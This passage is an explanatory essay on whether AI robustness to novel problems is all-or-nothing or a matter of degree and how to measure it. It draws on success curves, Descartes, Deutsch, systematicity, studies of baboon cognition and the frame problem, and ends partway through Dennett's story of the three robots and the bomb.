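# Is AI robustness to novel problems all-or-nothing or a matter of degree, and how can it be measured?

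## What counts as a novel problem, and what "all-or-nothing" could mean

Robustness to novel problems is the extent to which an artificial intelligence (AI) system keeps succeeding when the problems it meets are unlike those in its training. A novel problem is one that the system's training, built-in knowledge and past experience did not prepare it for. Some researchers and philosophers hold that a system either has the ability to cope with unfamiliar problems or lacks it, and that this is a difference in kind, meaning one that more of the same ability could not bridge. Others hold that robustness is a matter of degree. Part of the disagreement is verbal, because "novel", "robust" and "all-or-nothing" each have several meanings.

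The question matters in practice because models can fail outside the laboratory. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes a machine-learning model (a program that learns from example data) that matched certified ophthalmologists at grading eye scans for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes. In a field study in Thailand, the model could not grade many of the scans because the lighting was poor. Another model had learned to diagnose pneumonia from X-rays partly by using irrelevant details, such as hooks at the edges of the images.

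### Small changes and new tasks

Both models kept the same task while the light or the hospital changed. Much research on robustness concerns small changes of this sort, such as noise in an image, a misspelt word or a reworded question. Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness suits such cases well. It has four parts: a target that should stay stable (say, the model's accuracy), a modifier that varies (the lighting), a domain D (the range of lighting that matters) and a tolerance α (how far the target may move). If T is the accuracy under normal conditions and T_m is the accuracy when the modifier has the value m, the target is robust if T and T_m differ by at most α for every m in D. Suppose accuracy is 90% in good light and a clinic will accept a loss of five percentage points. A model passes if its accuracy stays at 85% or above in every room, and fails if it drops to 84% in the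 dimmest one. The verdict is yes or no, although lighting and accuracy both vary by degree, and whoever chooses α and D sets the threshold for passing.

Handling a new task requires more. A language model (a system that learns to predict and produce text) may write good Python and then have to program in an esoteric language, one that its inventor meant as a curiosity. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tests this, using the model's results in mainstream languages as the baseline. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) reviewed 449 papers on language-processing systems and found six types of transfer under study. These include transfer to new tasks, new languages and new combinations of known elements, as well as robustness in the narrow sense of ignoring accidental regularities in the training data.

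Failure on a novel problem can mean different things. A system that solves a problem and then fails a trivial rewording of it probably never had the skill its score suggested. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe this as a gap between performance (what a system does on a test) and competence (the underlying ability). But a system that fails in a programming language it has never seen may only lack information that anybody would need.

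Small changes are convenient because an experimenter can increase them gradually. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch on simple machine-written stories, which should contain no typing errors. The experimenters then put one error into a chosen share of the words. Every misspelling was new to the model, and the share of misspelt words determined how far the text differed from the training data. So novelty can come in degrees, whether or not success does.

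### New for whom

Whether a problem is novel depends on whose experience it is compared with. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, distinguishes situations that the system has not encountered from situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered. One of his examples is a 1960s program that solved geometric analogies like those in intelligence tests. An individual puzzle might be new to the program, but its developer knew that type of puzzle thoroughly and had written the solution method into the code. Chollet argues that in such a case the developer has solved the problem. Margaret Boden's *Computer models of creativity* adds a wider category by distinguishing ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A theorem that mathematicians proved long ago can still be a novel problem for a system that has never encountered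 it or anything like it.

Experience also needs a definition. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a record of every state of the world that the agent has encountered, whether or not the agent remembers it. Novelty then depends on how dissimilar the present state is from that record. According to *NovPhy* (2023), a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA instead counts a situation as novel if it violates an assumption in the agent's model of the world. The two definitions can disagree. A chess position that has never occurred before is missing from the record but violates no assumption of a competent player, whereas a game in which the bishops start moving like knights does violate one.

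The training text of large language models is enormous and often secret. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of tests with made-up words, which psychologists use to see whether children can form plurals they have never heard. The same test is hard to interpret for a language model, because outsiders usually cannot check whether the words were already in its training text.

### In-distribution, out-of-distribution, interpolation, extrapolation

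Machine-learning researchers usually describe novelty in terms of a distribution, which is the source that examples come from and how often each kind appears. Test problems are in-distribution if they come from the same source and range as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. The traditional test is in-distribution by design, since the researcher shuffles one collection of examples, trains the system on most of it and tests on the rest. High scores on such tests can mislead. Hupkes and colleagues recount that scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks from 2018, rose from between 60 and 70 to above 90 in less than a year. Meanwhile, other studies found that models with the best scores on shuffled data did worse when the genre, topic or sentence length changed.

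A distribution can shift because only the inputs change, or because the correct answers change too. In *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, Hornischer (2026) gives an example of the first kind, a model that learns from patients at a few hospitals and is then used at many. Freiesleben and Grote give an example of the second: a dry cough and a lost sense of smell were clear signs of COVID-19 in 2020 but much weaker ones by the end of 2022, after the virus had mutated. A model from 2020 would make mistakes on patients whose symptoms look familiar. Mathematical theory is of limited help with either kind of shift. According to Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, the main formal theories of learning cover test data from the same distribution as the training data, and no guarantees exist for out-of-distribution data in general.

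Interpolation and extrapolation are a second pair of terms, which come from geometry. We can treat each example as a point whose coordinates are its measurable features. The convex hull of the training set is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all its points. For points on a line, this is the stretch from the lowest to the highest, and for points on a page, it is the area inside a rubber band around them. Handling a new point inside the hull is interpolation, and handling one outside it is extrapolation. We might naturally expect a system to do well inside the hull and badly outside it.

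Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that this expectation breaks down for data with many features. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point will almost surely fall outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d. The result holds in the limit of large d, but as a rough guide, d = 100 would require about 11 trillion examples, and even a small photograph has far more than 100 features. They also tested real images, using the internal features of a trained image-recognition network. With 10 of those features, 90% of ImageNet test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 20 the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. Image classifiers work well on such test images, so being outside the hull cannot be what makes a system fail.

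Millière and Buckner use a looser definition, on which interpolation covers cases sufficiently similar to the training examples and extrapolation covers cases with little or no support in those examples. On this definition, the sceptical claim that language models succeed mainly by interpolating could still be true. The difficulty is then deciding what counts as similar. For example, two long additions with no digits in common are very different as strings of characters but very similar as uses of the same rule.

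### Chollet's levels

Chollet arranges systems by how far they can go from what they know. At the bottom is absence of generalisation: a program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game meets no uncertainty, so there is nothing for it to generalise to. Local generalisation handles new examples of a known task, as when an image classifier tells apart cats and dogs in photographs it has not seen. Broad generalisation handles a whole category of related tasks, including situations that the makers did not foresee. His example is a household robot that can walk into any kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalisation handles entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything earlier, and in 2019 he named humans, and possibly other intelligent species, as its only examples. (The formula for intelligence in the same work is a separate proposal.)

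Chollet uses the word "robustness" only for the local level of generalization, whereas robustness to novel problems in the wide sense also covers the broad and extreme levels. He calls the levels a spectrum, but their descriptions change in kind, from anticipated variation within one task to unanticipated tasks. His definitions leave open whether a system gets from local to extreme generalization by improving steadily or by acquiring something it lacked.

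### The success curve

A success curve makes this disagreement easier to state. It plots a system's success rate against the difficulty or the unfamiliarity of the problems. (These are different axes. A very long multiplication is difficult but familiar, and a simple game with new rules is the reverse.) Take two invented systems, Step and Slope, and six levels of unfamiliarity:

| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Average |
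| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Slope | 88% | 77% | 60% | 40% | 23% | 12% | 50% |

The average hides the difference between Step and Slope. Step scores 100% on problems from levels 1 to 3 and 0% on those from levels 4 to 6, while Slope scores 75% and 25%.

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) use plots of this kind with difficulty on the horizontal axis. In their example, two agents both average 0.625, but one is reliable on easy items and then drops sharply, while the other is inconsistent at every difficulty and fails one whole domain. They define generality narrowly, as covering all tasks up to a given difficulty, so an agent that succeeds at everything up to some difficulty and fails at everything beyond it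 gets the maximum generality score. A sudden drop is therefore not a defect in itself, since it may mean that a system has mastered every task up to the limit of its ability.

Another common summary is the level at which success crosses 50%. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) measures a model's ability this way, after fitting an S-shaped (logistic) curve to its results. But Step and Slope have the same 50% point, halfway between levels 3 and 4, and differ in steepness. Slope's figures follow the formula 1/(1 + e^(a(h − 3.5))), where h is the level and the steepness a is 0.8. If a is raised to 10, the formula gives 99.3% at level 3 and 0.7% at level 4, which would look exactly like Step in any ordinary test. A step is the limiting case of a slope, so asking whether success collapses or fades amounts to asking how steep the curve is.

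### Four claims under one name

People who argue over whether robustness is all-or-nothing may have any of four claims in mind.

The strict claim is that the ability to handle novel problems is either present or absent. Adler's *Intellect* (2020, a posthumous reprint) gives the classic statement of the contrast between differences in degree and differences in kind. Two things differ in degree when both have a property and one has more of it, as with a longer and a shorter runway. They differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, as a triangle has angles and a circle has none. Adler was writing about humans and other animals, but the distinction also applies to AI. Economos (1968), in *Identity and "The Difference"*, objects that differences in kind are easy to find, since a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one. To be interesting, the strict claim has to name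 a property that matters for unfamiliar problems and that no amount of ordinary improvement would supply. Economos also notes that Adler's scheme allows for merely apparent differences in kind, where two things are far apart and no intermediate happens to exist. A wide gap between today's systems and people would therefore not establish the strict claim.

A weaker claim is that the ability varies by degree but has an important threshold. Adler's example is water. Ice, liquid and steam seem to differ in kind, but he calls such a difference "superficial" because it comes from the motion of the molecules, which varies by degree. Water's thresholds are physical facts, whereas an examiner chooses a performance threshold, the score above which a system counts as able to do something. A pass mark of 70% is therefore no evidence that anything special happens at 70%.

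Robustness could also come in degrees without fitting on a single scale. One system may handle rewording well and changed rules badly, while another does the opposite. Neither is then more robust overall unless we decide how much each ability counts. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues cite a video-game competition in which different programs did best on different games. *General Scales* describes tasks by 19 kinds of demand. If robustness is like this, measuring it requires a profile of separate scores, and some pairs of systems cannot be ranked.

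The remaining claim is about what produces the scores. Two systems might use different kinds of method, one a general procedure and the other a store of special cases, even if their scores differ only by degree or not at all. Suppose two systems take an addition test from a published workbook. One adds column by column and has a 2% chance of a slip in each column, so its chance of getting an n-digit sum right is 0.98^n, which is 98% for one digit, 90% for five, 82% for ten and 67% for twenty. The other cannot add, but has memorised the workbook's answers to 98% of the one-digit sums, 90% of the five-digit sums and so on. Their accuracy falls along the same smooth curve as the sums get longer. On new ten-digit sums, the adder still gets about 82% right and the memoriser almost none. Repeating the old test would also distinguish them, because the adder would slip in new places while the memoriser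 would miss the same sums again.

Real networks show both sorts of method. Millière and Buckner describe a network that learned the board game Othello from records of play and reliably predicts legal moves. Later analysis suggested that it relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules. They also describe a network that learned to trace the values of variables through short programs. During training it moved from shallow shortcuts to a general mechanism that worked whatever the variables were. This second case matters to the dispute because more training of the same network produced a difference in kind between methods. Adler would have to call that difference superficial, however much it changed what the network could do.

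Experiments on human learning show that an average can hide how individuals learn. In *Neurocomputational modeling of rule abstraction and memorization during probabilistic stimulus-reward learning*, two tasks produced almost identical average learning curves. In one task, individual participants guessed for many trials and then solved it suddenly, as if they had found the rule. In the other, they improved gradually as they memorised the items. Sudden individual jumps can produce a smooth average. If 20 people guess at 50% until they find a rule and score 100% from then on, and one of them finds it in each block of trials, the group average rises by a steady 2.5 points a block. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* repeats an old warning by the psychologist William Estes that infinitely many sets of individual curves can produce the same average curve. Individual jumps can also be smaller. Donner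 and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, analysed 25,280 individual curves and found that several segments described them better than one smooth curve did, with a brief dip at each join and usually better performance afterwards. These curves show performance over time rather than over increasing unfamiliarity, but averaging has the same effect on both, so a gentle decline across many types of problem could consist of sharp drops at different places.

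Which claim is true affects how people should test a system and predict what it will do. If success falls like Slope's, results on moderately unfamiliar problems help predict results at the next level of unfamiliarity. If it falls like Step's, a system can have a perfect record right up to the drop, so testers must go beyond the conditions of use to find where the drop occurs. Where methods differ in kind, testers need fresh problems or a look inside the system, because more questions from the old source will not distinguish a system that adds from one that has memorised answers. If robustness is a profile, a single score will mislead someone whose problems differ from those tested. For forecasters, a trend in scores is a reasonable guide to when robust systems will arrive if robustness accumulates, but a poor one if it depends on a method that current systems lack. Even a good test may become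 outdated, because the uses of a language model keep changing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore compares checking a model's robustness to monitoring a moving system rather than certifying a fixed one.

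## The case for a difference in kind

René Descartes argued in Part V of his *Discourse on the Method* (1637) that general problem-solving ability differs in kind from skill at particular tasks. Later authors have drawn support for this view from the theory of computation, the structure of language and experiments on animals. Its proponents disagree about what can have the general ability. Descartes attributed it to people but not to animals or machines, while some modern versions of the view allow that a machine could have it.

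### Reason as a universal instrument

Descartes imagined machines that looked and moved like people, and proposed two ways of telling them apart from us, by their conversation and by their actions. A machine might utter words when touched, but it could not reply sensibly to whatever people said in front of it, as even "the dullest of men can do" (quoted in Millière and Buckner). It might also do some things as well as we do, or better, but it would inevitably fail at others.

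Descartes argued that reason is a universal instrument, useful in every kind of situation, whereas a machine needs a separate arrangement of its parts for each action. Life presents too many situations for a machine to have an arrangement for each, so every machine will fail somewhere. He claimed only that a machine with enough arrangements was impossible in practice, so his argument is partly about numbers, and a rough calculation supports it. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^30 strings of ten words. If only one string in a trillion made sense, a machine with a stored reply to each would still need 10^18 replies.

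The weak premise is that each arrangement serves only one action. A pocket calculator uses one procedure for every sum, not a separate part for each. Language models also do more than retrieve stored replies. According to Millière and Buckner, they memorise some passages word for word, but they can memorise only a limited amount and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. They can converse on virtually any topic and reliably pass short Turing tests, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation.

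So Descartes was wrong about conversation, at least in short exchanges, but that doesn't mean language models have a universal instrument. Procedures can range in breadth from a single action to all actions, and Descartes gave no reason why a machine's procedures should stay narrow. Failing at some tasks while excelling at others doesn't prove that a machine lacks reason either, since people do the same.

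### The jump to universality

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, thinks that a machine could have the universal instrument but that no series of small improvements leads to it. His essay on the Oxford Martin School website (2012) starts from the universality of computation, which means that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical process as finely as we like. Brains are physical objects, so some program would do what a brain does. In Naval's *The Deutsch Files II* (2024), he remarks that aliens might have computers that are faster or have more memory, but that those computers could not compute anything ours cannot.

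Deutsch also argues that people can explain anything that has an explanation. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes the argument from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. If some fact were beyond us only because we think too slowly or remember too little, computers could make up the difference. If it were beyond us for any other reason, part of the world would be inexplicable, and Deutsch regards that idea as an appeal to the supernatural. He guesses that any real AI would have the same ability, and that "we should expect AI to be achieved in a jump to universality". A program can get better at imitating human thought by degrees, but in his view this brings it no closer to thinking.

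Numeral systems are an example of such a jump. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers grow, whereas ten digits and the rule of place value are enough to write every whole number. A modest change in the rules removes the limit, and no further change can extend the range of whole numbers that can be written.

Whether explanation works like numerals is less clear. Deutsch allows that there may be intermediate levels of universality, but doubts it because explanation, consciousness and related attributes seem to have arrived together in humans. Humans are a single case, however, and nobody can observe the early stages. A participant in the online discussion objects that only a machine with unlimited memory is universal, so a finite brain is not. Another answers that people can create more memory when they need it, with pencil and paper for example. A third replies that the understanding would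 then belong to the person and the pencil together, since someone can carry out every step of a calculation without grasping what it is for.

This last reply shows the main gap in the argument. Deutsch treats computation and explanation as separate kinds of universality, so he needs a separate argument for explanation. The one he gives overlooks the possibility that one kind of mind could understand the explanation of a fact and another could not, without anything supernatural. He could answer that our brains, with enough added memory, could run the other mind's program. But it is unclear whether we would then understand what that mind understands.

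Even if Deutsch is right about what minds can do in principle, robustness concerns what a system does with the time and data it has. He concedes the point about time in Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, where he mentions the travelling-salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Some versions of it would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. For n cities there are (n − 1)!/2 possible round trips. A computer that checks a billion a second needs 11 minutes for 16 cities, almost three hours for 17 and nearly two years for 20. Its method works for any number of cities, but in one hour it can finish 16 cities but not 17. A computer a thousand times faster could finish 19 in that hour. Cleverer programs do much better on the same machine, so knowing that the machine is universal helps very little in predicting where it will fail.

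More than one rule can fit a few examples. If a puzzle gives the numbers 2, 4, 8 and asks for the next one, the answer is 16 if each number doubles and 14 if the gaps grow by two. A universal computer can run either rule, but its universality doesn't help it choose between them. Choosing well from a few examples is a large part of solving a novel problem.

The same point applies to people. Dwarkesh Patel cited a survey that put 21–24% of American adults at the lowest level of literacy, where people cannot total a bank deposit slip, and asked Deutsch whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replied that, brain damage aside, their limits lie in what they have learned and want to learn. He also guessed that an ape's brain could run a human mind if somebody could install one. On this account, apes and people both have universal hardware but differ in their programs.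 All people have the human program, but their performance still varies enormously, so two universal explainers could have very different success curves.

Deutsch's distinction is also hard to test by performance alone. Patel described a cat that jumps from a worktop onto a door handle without having seen another cat do it. Deutsch answered that evolution has equipped animals with sophisticated programs that work in unfamiliar surroundings. A wolf chasing a rabbit, for example, always runs through a new pattern of trees. He does not count this as creativity, so an animal or machine could be quite robust to novel problems without being creative in his sense. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him about a future model that solved quantum gravity and explained why it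 had picked that problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would change his mind. It is a demanding test, and it gives no guidance about systems that fall short of it.

### Abilities that come in clusters

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a case that does not assume unlimited ability. They observed that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", a property they called systematicity. A tourist, by contrast, can memorise any line in a phrase book and still have no idea how to say anything else. Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that nobody has a native language made up of unrelated sentences or a mind made up of unrelated thoughts.

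A small language shows how much this matters for novelty. With 10 names and 10 verbs, there are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 sentences of the form name, verb, name, including ones such as "John loves John". Somebody who knows the 20 words and the rule of word order can understand them all, while a phrase-book learner has to memorise 1,000 entries. An eleventh name raises the total to 11 × 10 × 11 = 1,210. The first learner can understand the 210 new sentences after learning that one word, while the phrase-book learner has to memorise 210 more entries.

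Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation is that sentences and thoughts are structures built from reusable parts. Their target was connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units whose connections strengthen or weaken with experience. Suppose such a network has one feature for John as the lover and another for John as the loved. These features are no more closely related to each other than to an unrelated feature, such as having a handle, so the network could learn to represent John as the lover and be unable to represent him as the loved. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that, because minds do not have such gaps, the mind is not a connectionist network, though a network might be the hardware for a system of symbols.

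Fodor and Pylyshyn did not claim that every ability comes in clusters. We learn vocabulary item by item, so a person can know "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer". They also did not expect perfect performance. Most readers get lost in "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", although they can follow the same construction in shorter sentences. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland took this difficulty as evidence against an unlimited ability to process such structures. Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed it to limited memory and attention, and pointed out that people often do better with more time or with pencil and paper.

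*Systematicity redux* sets out the resulting dilemma for connectionists. If their networks cannot explain systematicity, connectionism fails as a theory of the mind. If the networks explain it by implementing a language of thought (a system of mental symbols with a grammar), connectionism offers no alternative to the theory Fodor and Pylyshyn preferred. The dilemma is serious for a theory of the mind, but someone who only wants a robust machine can accept the second outcome, because a network that learns to use structured symbols is still systematic.

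There is evidence that networks can learn this kind of structure. Millière and Buckner describe models that were trained only on sentences with the subject next to the verb, yet still made the two agree when many words separated them. When researchers in another experiment erased information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity, the model's verb agreement got worse, which suggests that it was using that information. Networks from the first years after 1988 were somewhat systematic, but much less so than people. Clusters may therefore have gaps, at least in machines, and experiments on recombining known parts can measure how many. The 1988 argument gives good reason to think that a structured method differs in kind from a phrase book, but much less reason to think that a network must have one or the other.

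### The gap between humans and other animals

Fodor and Pylyshyn expected animals to be systematic too. They were prepared to bet that an animal able to learn to pick the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle could also learn the reverse. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argued instead for a difference in kind between human and animal minds, which Charles Darwin had called a difference of degree. They argued that animals learn relations they can perceive, such as one shape being larger than another, but that only humans reason about relations between relations. Young children, for example, see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, though the animals and their homes look nothing alike.

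Much of the evidence comes from tests of sameness. In a relational matching task, an animal sees a pair such as AA and has to choose BB over CD, or sees EF and has to choose GH over JJ. Apes can pass, and baboons and pigeons can pass versions with larger groups of icons. Penn and colleagues point out that an animal could succeed without grasping "same" and "different" as abstract ideas, by choosing the display that is about as varied as the one it was shown first.

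Entropy, a measure of variety from information theory, can help tell the two methods apart. A display of identical icons has 0 bits of entropy however many there are, while a display of n different icons has log₂ n bits, which is 4 bits for 16 icons and 1 bit for 2. Someone who understands "different" should do equally well with 2 icons or 16. An animal that relies on variety should find two different icons hard to distinguish from two identical ones, but using fewer icons should not make identical displays harder for it to recognize.

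Joël Fagot and colleagues had run this comparison in 2001. Their baboons learned the task with 16 icons and coped with new icons. When the sample shrank to two icons, the baboons fell to chance on the "different" trials but did as well as before on the "same" trials. The change had no significant effect on the human participants. Only two baboons and two people took part, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much individuals vary. But the baboons' decline on only one kind of trial is still good evidence about their method, because a general loss of skill would probably have harmed both kinds.

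Poor transfer between tasks also supports a difference in kind. In another study, baboons had already learned to judge whether objects looked the same and to sort objects into food and non-food. They then had to treat two objects as "the same" if both were food or both were not. The baboons needed an average of 14,576 further trials to get 80% of new pairs right. An animal with one general idea of sameness should have needed far fewer. Even Sarah, a chimpanzee famous for completing analogies between geometric figures, turned out to be counting how many features changed. She treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and filling.

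Penn and colleagues describe a discontinuity "in the degree" to which humans and animals approximate a physical symbol system, which manipulates structured symbols by rules. They also accept that evolution has no unbridgeable gaps. Their claim is about living species and is compatible with a series of extinct intermediates. Suddendorf (2008) argues that the break appears only because all of our closest relatives have died out. He also considers it premature to attribute the gap to a single trait. If he is right about the extinctions, the gap is one of Adler's merely apparent differences in kind, though the differences between living baboons and people remain.

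Other critics doubt that the gap is built in. *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (2008) suggests that animals might show more advanced relational thought if they had the experiences that prepare children for it. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, accepts that animals do not process such relations the way humans do, but asks whether external symbols, such as words, produce the difference. Penn and colleagues believe that language and culture cannot fully explain the gap. If Lupyan's suggestion is right, the comparison with animals is a weaker argument against language models, whose training data consist largely of human symbols.

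### Present-day versions

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, makes a similar argument about language models. He holds that they lack "strong generalisation", the mix of abilities that lets people plan and act in unfamiliar situations without losing track of what is going on. As evidence he cites several puzzles that he thinks this one missing ability would explain. Experts get much more out of language models than amateurs do. The models combine great ability with obvious mistakes, need enormous amounts of data, and always seem close to general intelligence without reaching it. They also do well on tests of long-term planning but fail to repeat that success in the real world. In his view, human engineers and expert users make up for the missing ability. He also thinks correcting a particular mistake does little good, because a model that avoided it would soon fail somewhere else.

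Each puzzle has other possible explanations. Experts, for instance, get more out of most tools because they ask better questions and notice errors. Armstrong's definition also makes the claim difficult to test. He calls strong generalisation partly a "bucket category" and says nobody can specify it well enough to build a test that requires it. A model's success on a test is therefore always weak evidence of strong generalisation, because the model may have found some simpler pattern.

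In a more specific example, Armstrong disguised an old story for Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Diogenes is supposed to have answered Plato's definition of man as a featherless biped by holding up a plucked chicken. In Armstrong's version, somebody grabs a small, pale and rather stupid "fellow" by the neck and denies that he is human. The model's response mentioned the resemblance to the original story but not the possibility that the fellow was a chicken. Armstrong admits that the wording was misleading, which was the purpose of the test. However, he used a single prompt and had no human readers for comparison, and many people might also have assumed that the fellow was a person.

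Armstrong's account of how people cope with unfamiliar situations is more useful, because it divides the ability into steps. People notice that a situation does not fit their usual concepts, find concepts that do fit, and then weigh these against one another. He considers language models good at the weighing but poor at the first two steps, which are close to the frame problem, the difficulty of knowing what is relevant. He also expects the first machines that have the ability to be weaker at it than people. So the ability he describes has parts and varies in strength, even if he is right that present models lack something essential.

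*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* argues that general intelligence is real but has no sharp threshold. It is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the dangers of superhuman AI. Its main evidence is that humans fly faster than falcons and dive deeper than whales, although our ancestors never had to do either, so we must have inherited a broad ability to learn and solve problems. The supplement also says that generality "isn't all-or-nothing. It admits of degrees." For example, the chess computer Deep Blue could play only chess, while variants of the method behind the Go program AlphaGo also mastered chess and Atari games. The supplement denies that human intelligence is universal, a question on which the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis have clashed, and admits that no mature formal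 theory of generality exists.

The supplement describes two kinds of learning. Alice has moved to a new town and memorises the routes she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual trips, but Beth can drive to places she has never visited. They use different methods, but Beth's still allows for degrees, since her map may be detailed or sketchy and may cover the whole town or only the centre.

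### What the arguments predict

To test these arguments, we have to look at what makes success change and which answers go wrong together, not only at how steep the success curve is. Descartes' machine should succeed wherever it has an arrangement and fail elsewhere, but if its arrangements are scattered across many activities, its average success could decline gently. Fodor and Pylyshyn expect a gentle decline even from a mind with a fully general method, because long problems strain memory.

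One experiment is to compare a system's success under tight and generous limits on time and memory. If the system has a general method and lacks only time or memory, more of either should move its curve outwards, just as three hours instead of one let the travelling-salesman computer finish with 17 cities. Extra time does not help a system that only has stored answers. Deutsch's view implies that unfamiliarity should make a true explainer work harder and longer but never permanently limit what it can solve. The experiment can test a small part of that claim.

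Systematicity predicts that a system will tend to get related sentences right or wrong together. Suppose a system gets 80% of sentences like "John loves the girl" right, and 80% of their reversals. If the two abilities are independent, it should get both right 64% of the time, exactly one right 32% and neither 4%. If the abilities come together, it should get both right 80% of the time and neither 20%, apart from occasional slips. The average is 80% either way, so an ordinary success curve would not show the difference.

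The baboon experiment suggests testing a system by varying something that should not affect its answers. The number of icons is irrelevant to whether they are all the same, so a system that has grasped the relation should do equally well however many there are. A system that relies on how varied the icons are should do worse as their number falls, and its decline may well be gradual. A gradual decline would therefore be evidence that the system lacks the general ability, even though we might expect it to indicate a difference of degree.

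Armstrong's view predicts that a model will do much worse on unfamiliar work when it loses expert guidance or its harness, the software that controls what it sees, remembers and can do. It also predicts that new training data will fix the failures it covers and few others. If each new version of a model needed less help and less data for each unfamiliar task, that would count against a single missing ability. So would a gradual rise, from version to version, in how often pairs of related answers agreed. A defender of the difference in kind could still say that the model was using a general method on some problems and stored patterns on the rest, and that only the proportions were changing, and average scores alone could not rule that out.

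## The frame problem: knowing what is relevant in an unfamiliar situation

Any situation contains far more facts than a person or machine can consider, and only a few matter to the task. The frame problem is the difficulty of explaining how a system finds those few. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised it in 1969 as a narrow question about logic. Philosophers later widened it, and the wider version supports an argument that success in familiar, well-defined settings brings a machine no closer to coping with unfamiliar ones.

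### What an action leaves unchanged

McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program to work out the results of actions by logical deduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules:

- After Paint(x, c), object x has colour c.
- After Move(x, p), object x is at position p.

Suppose that object A is red and stands in the house. We paint it blue and then move it to the garden. The program can deduce that A is in the garden, but it cannot deduce that A is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. The obvious remedy is to add "frame axioms", which state what an action does not change:

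- Moving an object leaves its colour as it was.
- Painting an object leaves its position as it was.

Two actions and two properties make four action-property pairs. Two are effects, and the other two need a frame axiom each. With M actions and N properties there are M × N pairs, and nearly all of them need an axiom because most actions change very little. A robot with 100 actions and 1,000 properties, where each action changes one property, would need 100 × 999 = 99,900 axioms. In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett considers a shortcut, a single rule that blue things stay blue, and points out that the rule is false if anyone can paint them.

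People seem to assume by default that an action leaves something unchanged unless they have evidence otherwise. Classical logic cannot represent such a default, because adding premises never removes a conclusion. A program that has concluded that A is still blue cannot withdraw that conclusion when told that A was moved into a pot of red paint. Researchers therefore developed non-monotonic logics, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion.

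*Frame Problem* (Lormand, 1998) describes a simple story that caused trouble for these logics, called the Yale shooting problem. Fred is alive, somebody loads a gun, some time passes, and somebody fires the gun at Fred. By default, living creatures stay alive and loaded guns stay loaded. If the gun stayed loaded, Fred probably died. But a program could equally conclude that Fred is still alive and the gun became unloaded during the wait. Each version breaks one default, so counting broken defaults does not pick out the sensible one. One later proposal was to give up a default only when there is some reason to, and the shooting is a reason to doubt that Fred is alive.

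Ray Reiter's approach stays within classical logic by giving each property a rule that lists everything that can change it. In our example, an object changes colour only if somebody paints it. The robot would then need about 1,000 rules instead of 99,900. Lormand objects that this requires implausibly bold assumptions, for instance that we know all the possible causes of a given kind of effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia nevertheless describes the technical problem as more or less solved, because researchers now have several adequate ways to state what actions leave unchanged. Lormand's objection matters more for novel problems, because a list of causes can be complete for a world that somebody has already described, but an unfamiliar situation may include a cause that is missing from the list, such as the pot of paint in our example.

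### Three robots and a bomb

Dennett introduced the wider problem with a story about three robots. The first, R1, has to save its spare battery, which is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. It pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had the bomb's position in its memory but did not infer that the bomb would move with the wagon. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting on a proof about how often the wheels will turn, when the bomb explodes. The third robot, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, ignoring thousands of them, when the bomb goes off.

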